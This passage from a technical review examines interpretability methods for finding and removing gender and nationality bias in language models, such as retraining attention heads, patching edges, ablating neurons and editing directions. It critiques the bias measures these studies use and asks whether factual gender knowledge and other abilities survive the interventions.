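### Automated versions

Inspecting features by hand is slow, so *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaces human inspection with either a language model that judges which features are irrelevant to the profession or a classifier trained to predict gender that identifies the features to remove. The classifier requires gender labels, which SHIFT was designed to do without. This second method can be used to compare autoencoders, but it can't show that anyone would have found the shortcut without those labels.

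*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) turned the procedure into a standard test called Spurious Correlation Removal. The test sets a fixed number of features to zero, usually 20, and measures how much profession accuracy improves. It also uses Amazon reviews, so it doesn't depend entirely on gender and professions. In Gemma-2-2B, most kinds of autoencoder did worse as they grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. One likely reason is that a larger autoencoder splits a concept like gender into many narrow features, so removing a few leaves the others in place. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together, generally improved with size. A person using SHIFT could face the same problem, since narrower features may be easier to interpret, but it may be harder to find all of them.

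Other researchers have tried to improve the features or the search. In *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), autoencoders specialised for rare concepts raised SHIFT's profession accuracy by 1.7% and its worst-group accuracy by 12.5%. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) introduces CircuitLasso, a faster search that used fewer features and matched or slightly exceeded SHIFT's profession accuracy in three models. Both results come from the same biographies, where deleting words already nearly matches training on balanced data, so further gains on this task are weak evidence of how well a method would handle harder shortcuts.

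### First names and predicted occupations

Language models also use gender to predict occupations when nobody has built a shortcut into their training data. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, took 270 biographies for each of the 28 occupations, half about women and half about men, with the names and gendered pronouns removed. They inserted each of 470 first names into every biography and asked four models with up to 8 billion parameters for the person's occupation. Because only the name changed, any difference in a model's predictions for the same biography must come from the name.

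Llama-3.1-8B recognised pastors less often when their names were more common among women (a correlation of −0.55) and dietitians more often (0.68). It identified the writer of a book of sports devotions as a pastor when the name was Luis or Logan, but as a journalist when the name was Alejandra or Khadijah. These correlations measure how consistent the pattern is, not how many predictions change.

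Removing names and pronouns left some signs of gender in the biographies. One text about a dietitian mentions pregnancy and "becoming a new mom". The model answered "dietitian" when the name was Bonnie and "personal trainer" when it was Hunter. A male name in this text also conflicts with common expectations about mothers, which could partly explain the wrong answer.

An and colleagues then measured how female each name appeared inside the models, using a direction derived from nine word pairs such as "she" and "he". For each occupation, they correlated this measure with the probability of the right answer. Across occupations, these correlations broadly matched the bias in the models' predictions, with a correlation of 0.61 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.76 in Mistral-7B. But they missed biases for some occupations, including nurse and journalist, and wrongly indicated biases for others, including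 physician and accountant.

Conversely, mentioning a female-dominated occupation such as nursing made the models represent the same name as more female, especially if the name was ambiguous. A feature that seems to represent a person's gender may therefore also carry information about their job, which makes it harder to decide whether to remove it from a profession classifier.

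## What is lost when a bias circuit is removed

A general language model still has to use facts about gender after a stereotype is removed, unlike the profession classifier that SHIFT edited. Testing only for stereotypes won't show whether the model has kept those facts.

A claim that someone has located a bias and removed it therefore needs evidence on four points:

- The model relies less on the stereotype.
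- It still uses factual gender, for example after "sister" or when the text has already called someone "he".
- Its other abilities survive.
- All this holds on prompts worded differently from those used to find the components.

The other abilities matter partly because a damaged model can look fair. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied an older neuron-removal method to Llama-3.2-3B and tested it on StereoSet, where each item offers a stereotypical word, an anti-stereotypical word and an unrelated one. On the gender items, the share on which the model preferred the stereotypical word to the anti-stereotypical one fell from 82% to 45%, close to the ideal of 50%. But the share on which it preferred a meaningful word to the unrelated one also fell, from 98% to 66%. Much of the apparent fairness may have arisen because the model had lost much of its ability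 to choose sensible words.

### Retraining ten attention heads

An early positive result comes from Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*. They searched GPT-2 small for attention heads that affect the pronoun in 5,083 occupation prompts such as "The nurse said that", with "man" or "woman" as the contrast. They compared three search methods. One patches a single head at a time, and another removes edges whose absence barely changes the pronoun. The third, their own, is called DiffMask+. It learns a number m between 0 and 1 for each of the 144 heads and replaces the head's output h with

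(1 − m)h + mh′

where h′ is the head's output on the contrast prompt. Training favours values of m that reverse the pronoun preference while changing few heads and leaving the model's other predictions much as they were.

Both other methods also found five of the ten heads that DiffMask+ selected. Most of the selected heads were in the last few layers, whereas Vig and colleagues had found heads in the middle layers using WinoBias and a similar test. Chintam and colleagues take this as a sign that the prompt set influences which heads a search finds.

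They continued training the heads instead of disabling them, using about 26,000 natural sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns, and kept the rest of the model fixed. The table shows the results for the DiffMask+ heads and some alternatives. The three bias columns give the share of cases in which the model preferred the stereotypical option, so 50% would mean no preference. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

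| Parts retrained | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Occupation prompts | Gender agreement | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 63% | 84% | 95% | 23.7 |
| Ten DiffMask+ heads | 55% | 62% | 81% | 95% | 27.8 |
| Ten random heads | 58% | 61% | 83% | 96% | 27.7 |
| Last four attention layers | 58% | 60% | 81% | 94% | 26.7 |
| Whole model | 59% | 60% | 82% | 97% | 34.2 |

The gender agreement test checks whether a model prefers sentences like "Mary hurt herself" to "Mary hurt himself". Many later studies lack a test of factual gender like this one. The model with retrained DiffMask+ heads did as well on it as the original model.

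Retraining the DiffMask+ heads had an effect on CrowS-Pairs that retraining random heads did not. CrowS-Pairs differs in wording and subject from the prompts used for the search, so the effect generalised to some extent. It did not extend to WinoBias, where neither set of heads produced a statistically significant change. Perplexity rose by about 17% whichever set was retrained, so the loss of general ability seems to come from the retraining and not from the choice of heads.

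The heads found by the two other search methods gave results similar to DiffMask+'s, but the published scores for those two methods are identical in every column. The two methods didn't select exactly the same heads, so one row may be a copying error.

The model also kept most of its bias, still preferring the stereotypical pronoun on 81% of the occupation prompts, down from 84%. An intervention that changes the stereotype this little could leave factual gender intact even if the two were closely entangled. Chintam and colleagues show that a small reduction in bias is possible without a measurable loss of gender agreement, but they don't show this for a large reduction.

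### Edges for nationality and occupation

Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, tried a more direct removal, by patching edges, and measured its cost on two other language tasks. They studied GPT-2 small, GPT-2 large and a version of Llama-2 with about seven billion parameters. Their prompts cover 224 nationalities and 320 professions, each in two wordings:

| Subject | Wording | Neutral contrast | Nonsense contrast |
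|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Afghan people are so | Emirati people are so | Abc people are so |
| Nationality | As expected, Afghan people are so | As expected, Emirati people are so | As expected, Abc people are so |
| Profession | The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded | The broadcaster did a mistake, and everyone scolded | The xyz did a mistake, and everyone scolded |
| Profession | The doctor did a miracle, and everyone praised | The broadcaster did a miracle, and everyone praised | The xyz did a miracle, and everyone praised |

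"Emirati" serves as a contrast because no bias towards that nationality was observed in the models' output, and "broadcaster" because it led to the most gender-neutral predictions. These contrasts avoid the lexical gender that "man" and "woman" would introduce. However, the profession list includes gender-specific terms, so some lexical gender remains in the original prompts.

For each prompt, they looked at the ten likeliest next words. On the nationality prompts, a separate classifier decided whether each completed sentence was positive or negative. On the profession prompts, they compared the predicted words with lists of male and female words. They then considered two measures of bias:

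difference measure = P(positive or male words) − P(negative or female words)

one-sided measure = P(positive or male words)

Both measures are averages over the prompts. Chandna and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring edges and recorded how much each measure changed. The one-sided measure usually changed less, so they used it for the rest of the study, together with the neutral contrasts.

### Does the one-sided measure capture bias?

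The small change shows, at most, that the selected edges preserve the probability of positive or male words. It isn't evidence that this probability measures bias. The scale of the changes is also unclear, because two reported for Llama-2 are greater than 1, which is impossible for a difference between two total probabilities.

Two invented models show the problem. Suppose they give the following probabilities after "Afghan people are so":

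| | Positive words | Negative words | Difference measure | One-sided measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Model B | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.10 |

Model A has no preference, while Model B favours negative words five to one. Yet the one-sided measure makes B look less biased than A, so an intervention that turned A into B would count as a 75% reduction in bias.

In an appendix, Chandna and colleagues count negative words for nationalities with a negative bias. If they did the same in their main experiments, B would score 0.50, correctly ranking above A. But A would still score 0.40 despite having no preference. The measure also falls when probability moves from positive to neutral words, or when damage to the model makes its predictions less definite.

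Even the difference measure doesn't compare nationalities with each other. If a model gave positive words a probability of 0.8 and negative words 0.1 for every nationality, it would treat them all alike and still score 0.7. This matters in practice because Llama-2 favoured positive words for 216 of the 224 nationalities. A measure of nationality bias should reflect how much the predictions vary from one nationality to another.

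The profession prompts have a similar problem, because GPT-2 small favoured male words after "everyone scolded" for 293 of the 320 professions. The total probability of male words therefore largely measures a tendency to continue with "him" whatever the profession, which is a gender bias but not an occupational stereotype.

### How stable the edges are

The highest-scoring edges for positive and negative nationality bias overlapped considerably, as did those for male and female bias in the profession prompts. The nationality and profession edges had almost nothing in common. Chandna and colleagues conclude that models handle the two kinds of bias separately. But the two sets of prompts also differ in grammar and in the type of word that comes next, an adjective after "are so" and usually a pronoun after "everyone scolded", so their edges would likely differ even if neither set involved bias.

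The two profession wordings shared many of their top edges, although one describes a mistake and the other a miracle. For nationalities, adding "As expected," replaced most of the edges and also changed the models' behaviour. The number of nationalities for which GPT-2 small favoured positive words rose from 92 to 141, while in GPT-2 large it fell from 139 to 69. The added phrase therefore changed whether the model favoured positive words for at least 49 nationalities in GPT-2 small and 70 in GPT-2 large. Testing a removal with only one of these wordings would show little about how the model describes Afghans in general.

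The top nationality edges also changed after further training, whether on sentences with positive words about every nationality or on texts by Shakespeare. The Shakespeare texts had nothing to do with nationality, and according to Chandna and colleagues, training on them didn't change the model's bias. Redundancy may explain some of the change in edges, but anyone who removes a bias by patching a fixed list of edges would need to recheck the list after each round of training.

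### What patching the edges cost

To reduce the bias, Chandna and colleagues replaced the activations on the top edges with those from a contrast version of each input, leaving the other edges unchanged. They did this for 400 edges in GPT-2 small, 1,000 in GPT-2 large and 3,000 in Llama-2, which is about 0.1% to 1.2% of each model's edges. They then tested the models on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether sentences are grammatically acceptable, and on CoNLL-2003, where the task is to find the names of people, places and organisations in a text.

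| Model | Prompts | Bias measure | Acceptability | Finding names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Nationality | −35.88% | −22.6% | −20.40% |
| | Nationality, "As expected," | −30.37% | −18.13% | −12.63% |
| | Profession, mistake | −21.85% | −0.66% | −2.70% |
| | Profession, miracle | −19.86% | −2.55% | −2.83% |
| GPT-2 large | Nationality | +8.89% | −3.09% | −6.03% |
| | Nationality, "As expected," | −71.30% | −4.67% | −3.37% |
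| | Profession, mistake | −2.87% | −6.43% | −0.18% |
| | Profession, miracle | −1.15% | −10.00% | −1.23% |
| Llama-2 | Nationality | −9.16% | −2.10% | −0.01% |
| | Nationality, "As expected," | −35.40% | −0.01% | +0.01% |
| | Profession, mistake | −28.84% | −5.70% | −6.28% |
| | Profession, miracle | −25.00% | −7.08% | −3.90% |

The damage follows no simple pattern. In GPT-2 small, patching the nationality edges did far more damage than patching the same number of profession edges. In GPT-2 large, patching the profession edges hardly changed the bias measure but lowered acceptability scores by 6% to 10%. In Llama-2, one nationality setting reduced the bias measure by 35% with almost no damage.

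The large reductions in GPT-2 small are the hardest to interpret. A model that loses more than a fifth of its score on grammatical acceptability may also give positive adjectives a lower probability, which would appear as less bias on the one-sided measure. Some of the edges are also so general that almost any prediction could depend on them. The highest-scoring nationality edge connects the last MLP layer to the output, and the highest-scoring profession edge connects the token input to the first MLP layer.

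Chandna and colleagues' method may exaggerate the damage. For the language tests, they took the replacement activations from corrupted test sentences, with either every noun replaced by "XYZ" or two random words swapped. Activations from nonsense nouns could make a model worse at judging a sentence no matter which edges carried them. Patching 400 random edges in the same way would have shown how much of the damage was specific to the edges linked to bias, but the study has no such comparison.

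Ablating random edges would also help test the claim that the bias is localised. Chandna and colleagues report that ablating the top 40% of edges lowered the bias measure by over 90% in GPT-2 small and Llama-2, and that GPT-2 large required 60%. If these are percentages of all edges, 40% of GPT-2 small is about 13,000 edges, which is not a small part of the model.

The study shows that patching edges linked to bias can harm other language abilities. It doesn't test factual gender, such as whether a patched model can still identify a sister as female.

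### Removing neurons from Llama and Olmo

Veloso and Schütze tested this on the benchmark they had used to compare factual and stereotypical circuits. They ranked MLP neurons by their contribution to the expected word in stereotyped prompts such as "The nurse identifies as". They estimated each contribution by averaging slopes, much as EAP-IG does for edges, but took the slopes between zero and the neuron's actual value. They then set the highest-ranked neurons to zero.

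The next table shows how zeroing 50 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B changes the probabilities of three possible answers: the expected word, the word for the opposite gender, and a neutral word ("they" or "person"). On StereoSet, the third answer is an unrelated word instead. Each probability is a percentage of the total for the three answers.

| Items | Expected word | Opposite word | Neutral or unrelated word |
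|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical, before | 67.66 | 28.90 | 3.43 |
| Stereotypical, after | 47.03 | 23.81 | 29.16 |
| Factual, before | 91.49 | 7.17 | 1.33 |
| Factual, after | 79.86 | 12.38 | 7.77 |
| StereoSet, before | 65.26 | 26.27 | 8.48 |
| StereoSet, after | 62.60 | 27.60 | 9.80 |

The removal lowered the probability of the expected word by about 21 points on the stereotypical items and 12 on the factual ones. On the stereotypical items, all of the lost probability went to the neutral word, and the opposite gender became less likely too. The ratio of the expected gender to the opposite one barely changed on those items, from 2.3 to 2.0, but it fell by about half on the factual items, from 12.8 to 6.5. The removal therefore seems to have affected stereotypes more when measured by the probability of the expected word, but a measure that compares only "she" with "he", as the standard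 logit difference does, would suggest that it weakened factual gender more.

The shift to neutral words after "nurse" is arguably the goal of debiasing, but giving more probability to "he" or "male" after "sister" is an error. Before the removal, the model preferred the expected word on every factual item. Afterwards it preferred the opposite word on 5.5% of them and the neutral word on another 5%.

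Some of the apparent neutrality may also come from a loss of grammatical ability. In a related test, Veloso and Schütze zeroed five neurons in Olmo-7b and counted the kinds of words among its ten most likely continuations of stereotyped pronoun prompts. Personal pronouns fell from 308 to 130, while verbs in their base form rose from 232 to 344. The model was less likely to predict any pronoun where the sentence needed one. Comparing only "she", "he" and "they" doesn't show this change because it leaves out all other words.

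Removing random neurons had practically no effect, so the damage depends on which neurons are removed. It also depends on the model and the type of ablation. When Veloso and Schütze set the 50 neurons to their average values instead of zero, the expected word in Llama lost only 6 points on stereotypical items and 3 on factual ones. In Olmo, this ablation harmed factual gender more than the stereotype by both measures. The expected word lost 14 points on stereotypical items and 33 on factual ones, and the share of factual items on which the model preferred the expected word fell from 99% to 73%.

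Veloso and Schütze also looked for neurons that mattered only for stereotypes. They zeroed 50 neurons in Llama that ranked highly on the stereotyped prompts but not on the factual ones. The probability of the expected word changed by only 0.3 points on both kinds of prompt, and no final answers changed. Most of the neurons that strongly affect stereotyped answers are therefore also needed for factual answers.

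They conclude that ablation is an unreliable way to remove gender bias and warn against using it without a filter. The results support this for neurons chosen by their contribution to the answer. Choosing neurons this way will tend to find a read-out shared by factual and stereotypical gender, so the experiment doesn't rule out that the two have separate sources earlier in the network.

### How a benchmark can hide the damage

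A researcher who tested the same removal only on StereoSet would have noticed no harm. The stereotypical word became slightly less likely and the anti-stereotypical word slightly more likely, though neither change was statistically significant. StereoSet contains items such as "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with "soft", "determined" and "fish" as the options. Unrelated options like "fish" can help show that a model has stopped making sense, as in the example from Llama-3.2-3B. But StereoSet isn't designed to check whether a model follows the gender specified in a text.

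*DiFair* (2023) is a benchmark that separates a model's knowledge of gender from its gender bias. Some of its sentences contain clues to a person's gender, and the model should strongly prefer words of that gender. Others contain no clues, and the model should have no preference. The benchmark scores each group separately and then combines the scores, so a model can't do well overall just by treating everyone as neutral.

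Veloso and Schütze used 49 of the sentences with clues and 63 of those without, and measured the gap between the most likely masculine and feminine words. When they zeroed only ten neurons in Llama, the gap in the sentences with clues fell from 45.6 to 40.3 points, a statistically significant loss of factual gender information. In the sentences without clues, where a smaller gap would mean less bias, the gap fell from 6.5 to 5.8 points, which wasn't significant.

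### Methods designed to spare factual gender

Ablating neurons is crude, and researchers have looked for ways to preserve factual gender since before the current circuit studies. Veloso and Schütze cite some methods that exempt gendered words such as "mother" from debiasing, and others that transform word vectors to remove the stereotype but keep factual gender.

Limisiewicz and colleagues' Dual Debiasing method erases some directions in the MLP layers but leaves those that mainly carry factual gender. They report that it reduces bias in English and in machine translation while preserving factual gender. Translation is a useful application because many languages require a translator to choose a gender for "doctor" or "nurse". The translator should base that choice on a "she" in the English text, not on a stereotype about the job.

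Since factual and stereotypical gender seem to share some directions, the method may not protect factual gender completely. Testing the edited model on GKnow's factual items would show whether it still follows "sister" with "she".

Yu and Ananiadou, in *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025), filter the neurons they edit to protect the model's other abilities. From 483,328 neurons, they first select 150 that matter on sentences chosen to reveal gender bias (100 from the MLP layers and 50 from attention), excluding neurons that act mainly at the start of the text. They then disable each of the 150 separately, measure the effect on gender bias and arithmetic, and use the results to choose 50 neurons to edit.

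This filter can reject neurons that the model needs for addition, but it doesn't test factual gender, so it can't reject neurons that the model needs for "sister". The GKnow results suggest that neurons that affect gendered answers but not arithmetic are likely to serve both facts and stereotypes. Replacing the arithmetic problems with prompts about sisters and brothers would make the filter search directly for neurons that matter only for stereotypes. In Llama-3.1-8B, it might find few that have much effect.

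### Heads and neurons in 2026

Studies from 2026 have tried finer interventions on attention heads and neurons, with mixed results and few direct tests of factual gender.

Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, removes only part of a head's output. The method first ranks heads by how strongly they affect the model's predictions on WinoBias sentences with "he" and "she" exchanged. For each selected head, it compares the output on up to 400 such pairs and finds the four directions that differ most. If x is the head's output and V the matrix whose rows are these directions, the new output is

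x′ = x − VᵀVx

This removes everything along the four directions and keeps the rest. A head in GPT-2 writes its output in 64 dimensions, so 60 remain.

Removing a few directions from 20 heads in GPT-2 reduced the average gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" from 15.3 to 9.8 points and raised perplexity from 71.4 to 75.6. Disabling the same number of heads completely reduced the gap to a similar 10.5 points but did much more harm, raising perplexity to 96.3. In BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, removing directions reduced the gap from 46.0 to 19.1 points with no loss in general language ability.

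But the directions come from exchanging "he" and "she", so they represent the gender of a pronoun, which is factual gender. The method isn't designed to separate this from stereotypes, and Jahan didn't test whether the models still used a pronoun stated in the text. Jahan acknowledges that equal scores for "he" and "she" are the wrong target when the difference matters to the meaning.

The gap isn't a clean measure of stereotypes either. If a model gave "he" a probability of 0.3 and "she" 0.1 after every occupation, its gap would be 20 points even though it treated nurses and mechanics alike. Halving both probabilities would halve the gap, but "he" would still be three times as likely as "she". Jahan also used WinoBias to choose the heads, find the directions and measure the result, and names this as a threat to the findings. On StereoSet, which has different wording, the scores of BERT and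 GPT-2 moved slightly further from neutral.

Lin and colleagues intervene on the numbers from which the model computes its logits, at the end of the network. One version of their method finds the numbers that make a model more certain of a person's gender in sentences like "The gender of this sensitive person is". The other finds the numbers that make it associate different adjectives with men and women. Both fix the selected numbers at a constant value. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two versions reduced the difference between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical answers on WinoBias from 25 points to 5 and 1. On StereoSet's gender items, the preference for the stereotypical word fell from 77% to about 69%, and the model still preferred meaningful words. Fixing randomly selected numbers generally worked less well, so the search contributed to the result.

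BBQ, a set of questions about people in short texts, comes closest to testing factual information. Some texts don't contain the answer, and the model should say it is unknown. Others state the answer, which may go against a stereotype. With the version based on adjectives, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 74.5% when the text didn't contain the answer, and fell only from 91.2% to 89.0% when it did. This is good evidence that the model still uses what a text says. But the scores are averages over gender, nationality and religion, and the questions don't test whether "sister" leads to "she".

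One of Lin and colleagues' definitions of fairness requires a model's output to stay about the same when only the demographic information in the prompt changes. The definition makes no exception for factual gender. Taken literally, it would require "she" to be about as likely after "The man said that" as after "The woman said that", though their experiments don't enforce it so strictly.

*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, 2026) looks for stereotypes about gender, race, profession and religion in GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B, with largely negative results. D'Souza first searched GPT-2 small for neurons that were more active on stereotypical words than on the alternatives. Some were more than 700,000 times as active, yet disabling any one of them lowered the likelihood of stereotypical sentences by no more than 2.4%. A ratio this large can arise when a neuron's activation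 on the alternatives is close to zero, so it doesn't necessarily mean the neuron is important.

D'Souza then trained a classifier to tell stereotypical from anti-stereotypical sentences using the outputs of the attention heads. It was right 73% of the time for GPT-2 small and 80% for Llama. Removing about 5% of the neurons from its input reduced its accuracy to chance. But when D'Souza zeroed 400 of the most important neurons in the language models themselves, their preference for stereotypes on StereoSet fell only from 56.0% to 55.9% in GPT-2 small and from 58.2% to 57.7% in Llama.

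D'Souza argues that many components carry the stereotype, so the model can do without a few of them. Or the classifier may have recognised the meaning of the words rather than the bias. One item pairs the stereotypical word "dirty" with "clean", and a classifier could learn that negative words are more often stereotypical. In GPT-2 small, the classifier reached 73% even with only the initial word vectors, before the model had combined the words into a sentence. In either case, finding where a model encodes the difference between two sentences didn't reveal what makes it prefer one of them. D'Souza evaluated the removal on StereoSet, so the experiment doesn't test factual gender.

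Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, studied five models that rank documents for a search engine. They compared the scores of documents that differed only in whether they used male, female or neutral words. In most of the models, a few attention heads in the last layers accounted for much of the difference in scores. The same heads also helped match words in the document with words in the query, so Chen and colleagues don't consider them a dedicated gender circuit.

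Replacing the heads' outputs with averages generally shrank the score differences between gendered documents, but not for the pairs of gendered and neutral documents with the largest differences. In those pairs, the neutral word often appeared in the query, as "partner" does in "when is a partner too tall?". The neutral document scored differently because it matched the query better, so the apparent effect of gender was partly an effect of relevance.

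Chen and colleagues also tried adding a gender direction to the models' activations. Adding it to the late attention heads shifted the ranking towards female or male documents, depending on the sign. But adding it to the initial word vectors shrank the difference between male and female documents whichever sign they used. If the direction controlled gender there, opposite signs should have had opposite effects. They say that changing the word vectors may simply have added noise.

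All 118 queries in the experiment were gender-neutral. A search engine should rank documents about women higher for a query about ovarian cancer, but the experiment didn't test whether a model still does so after the intervention.
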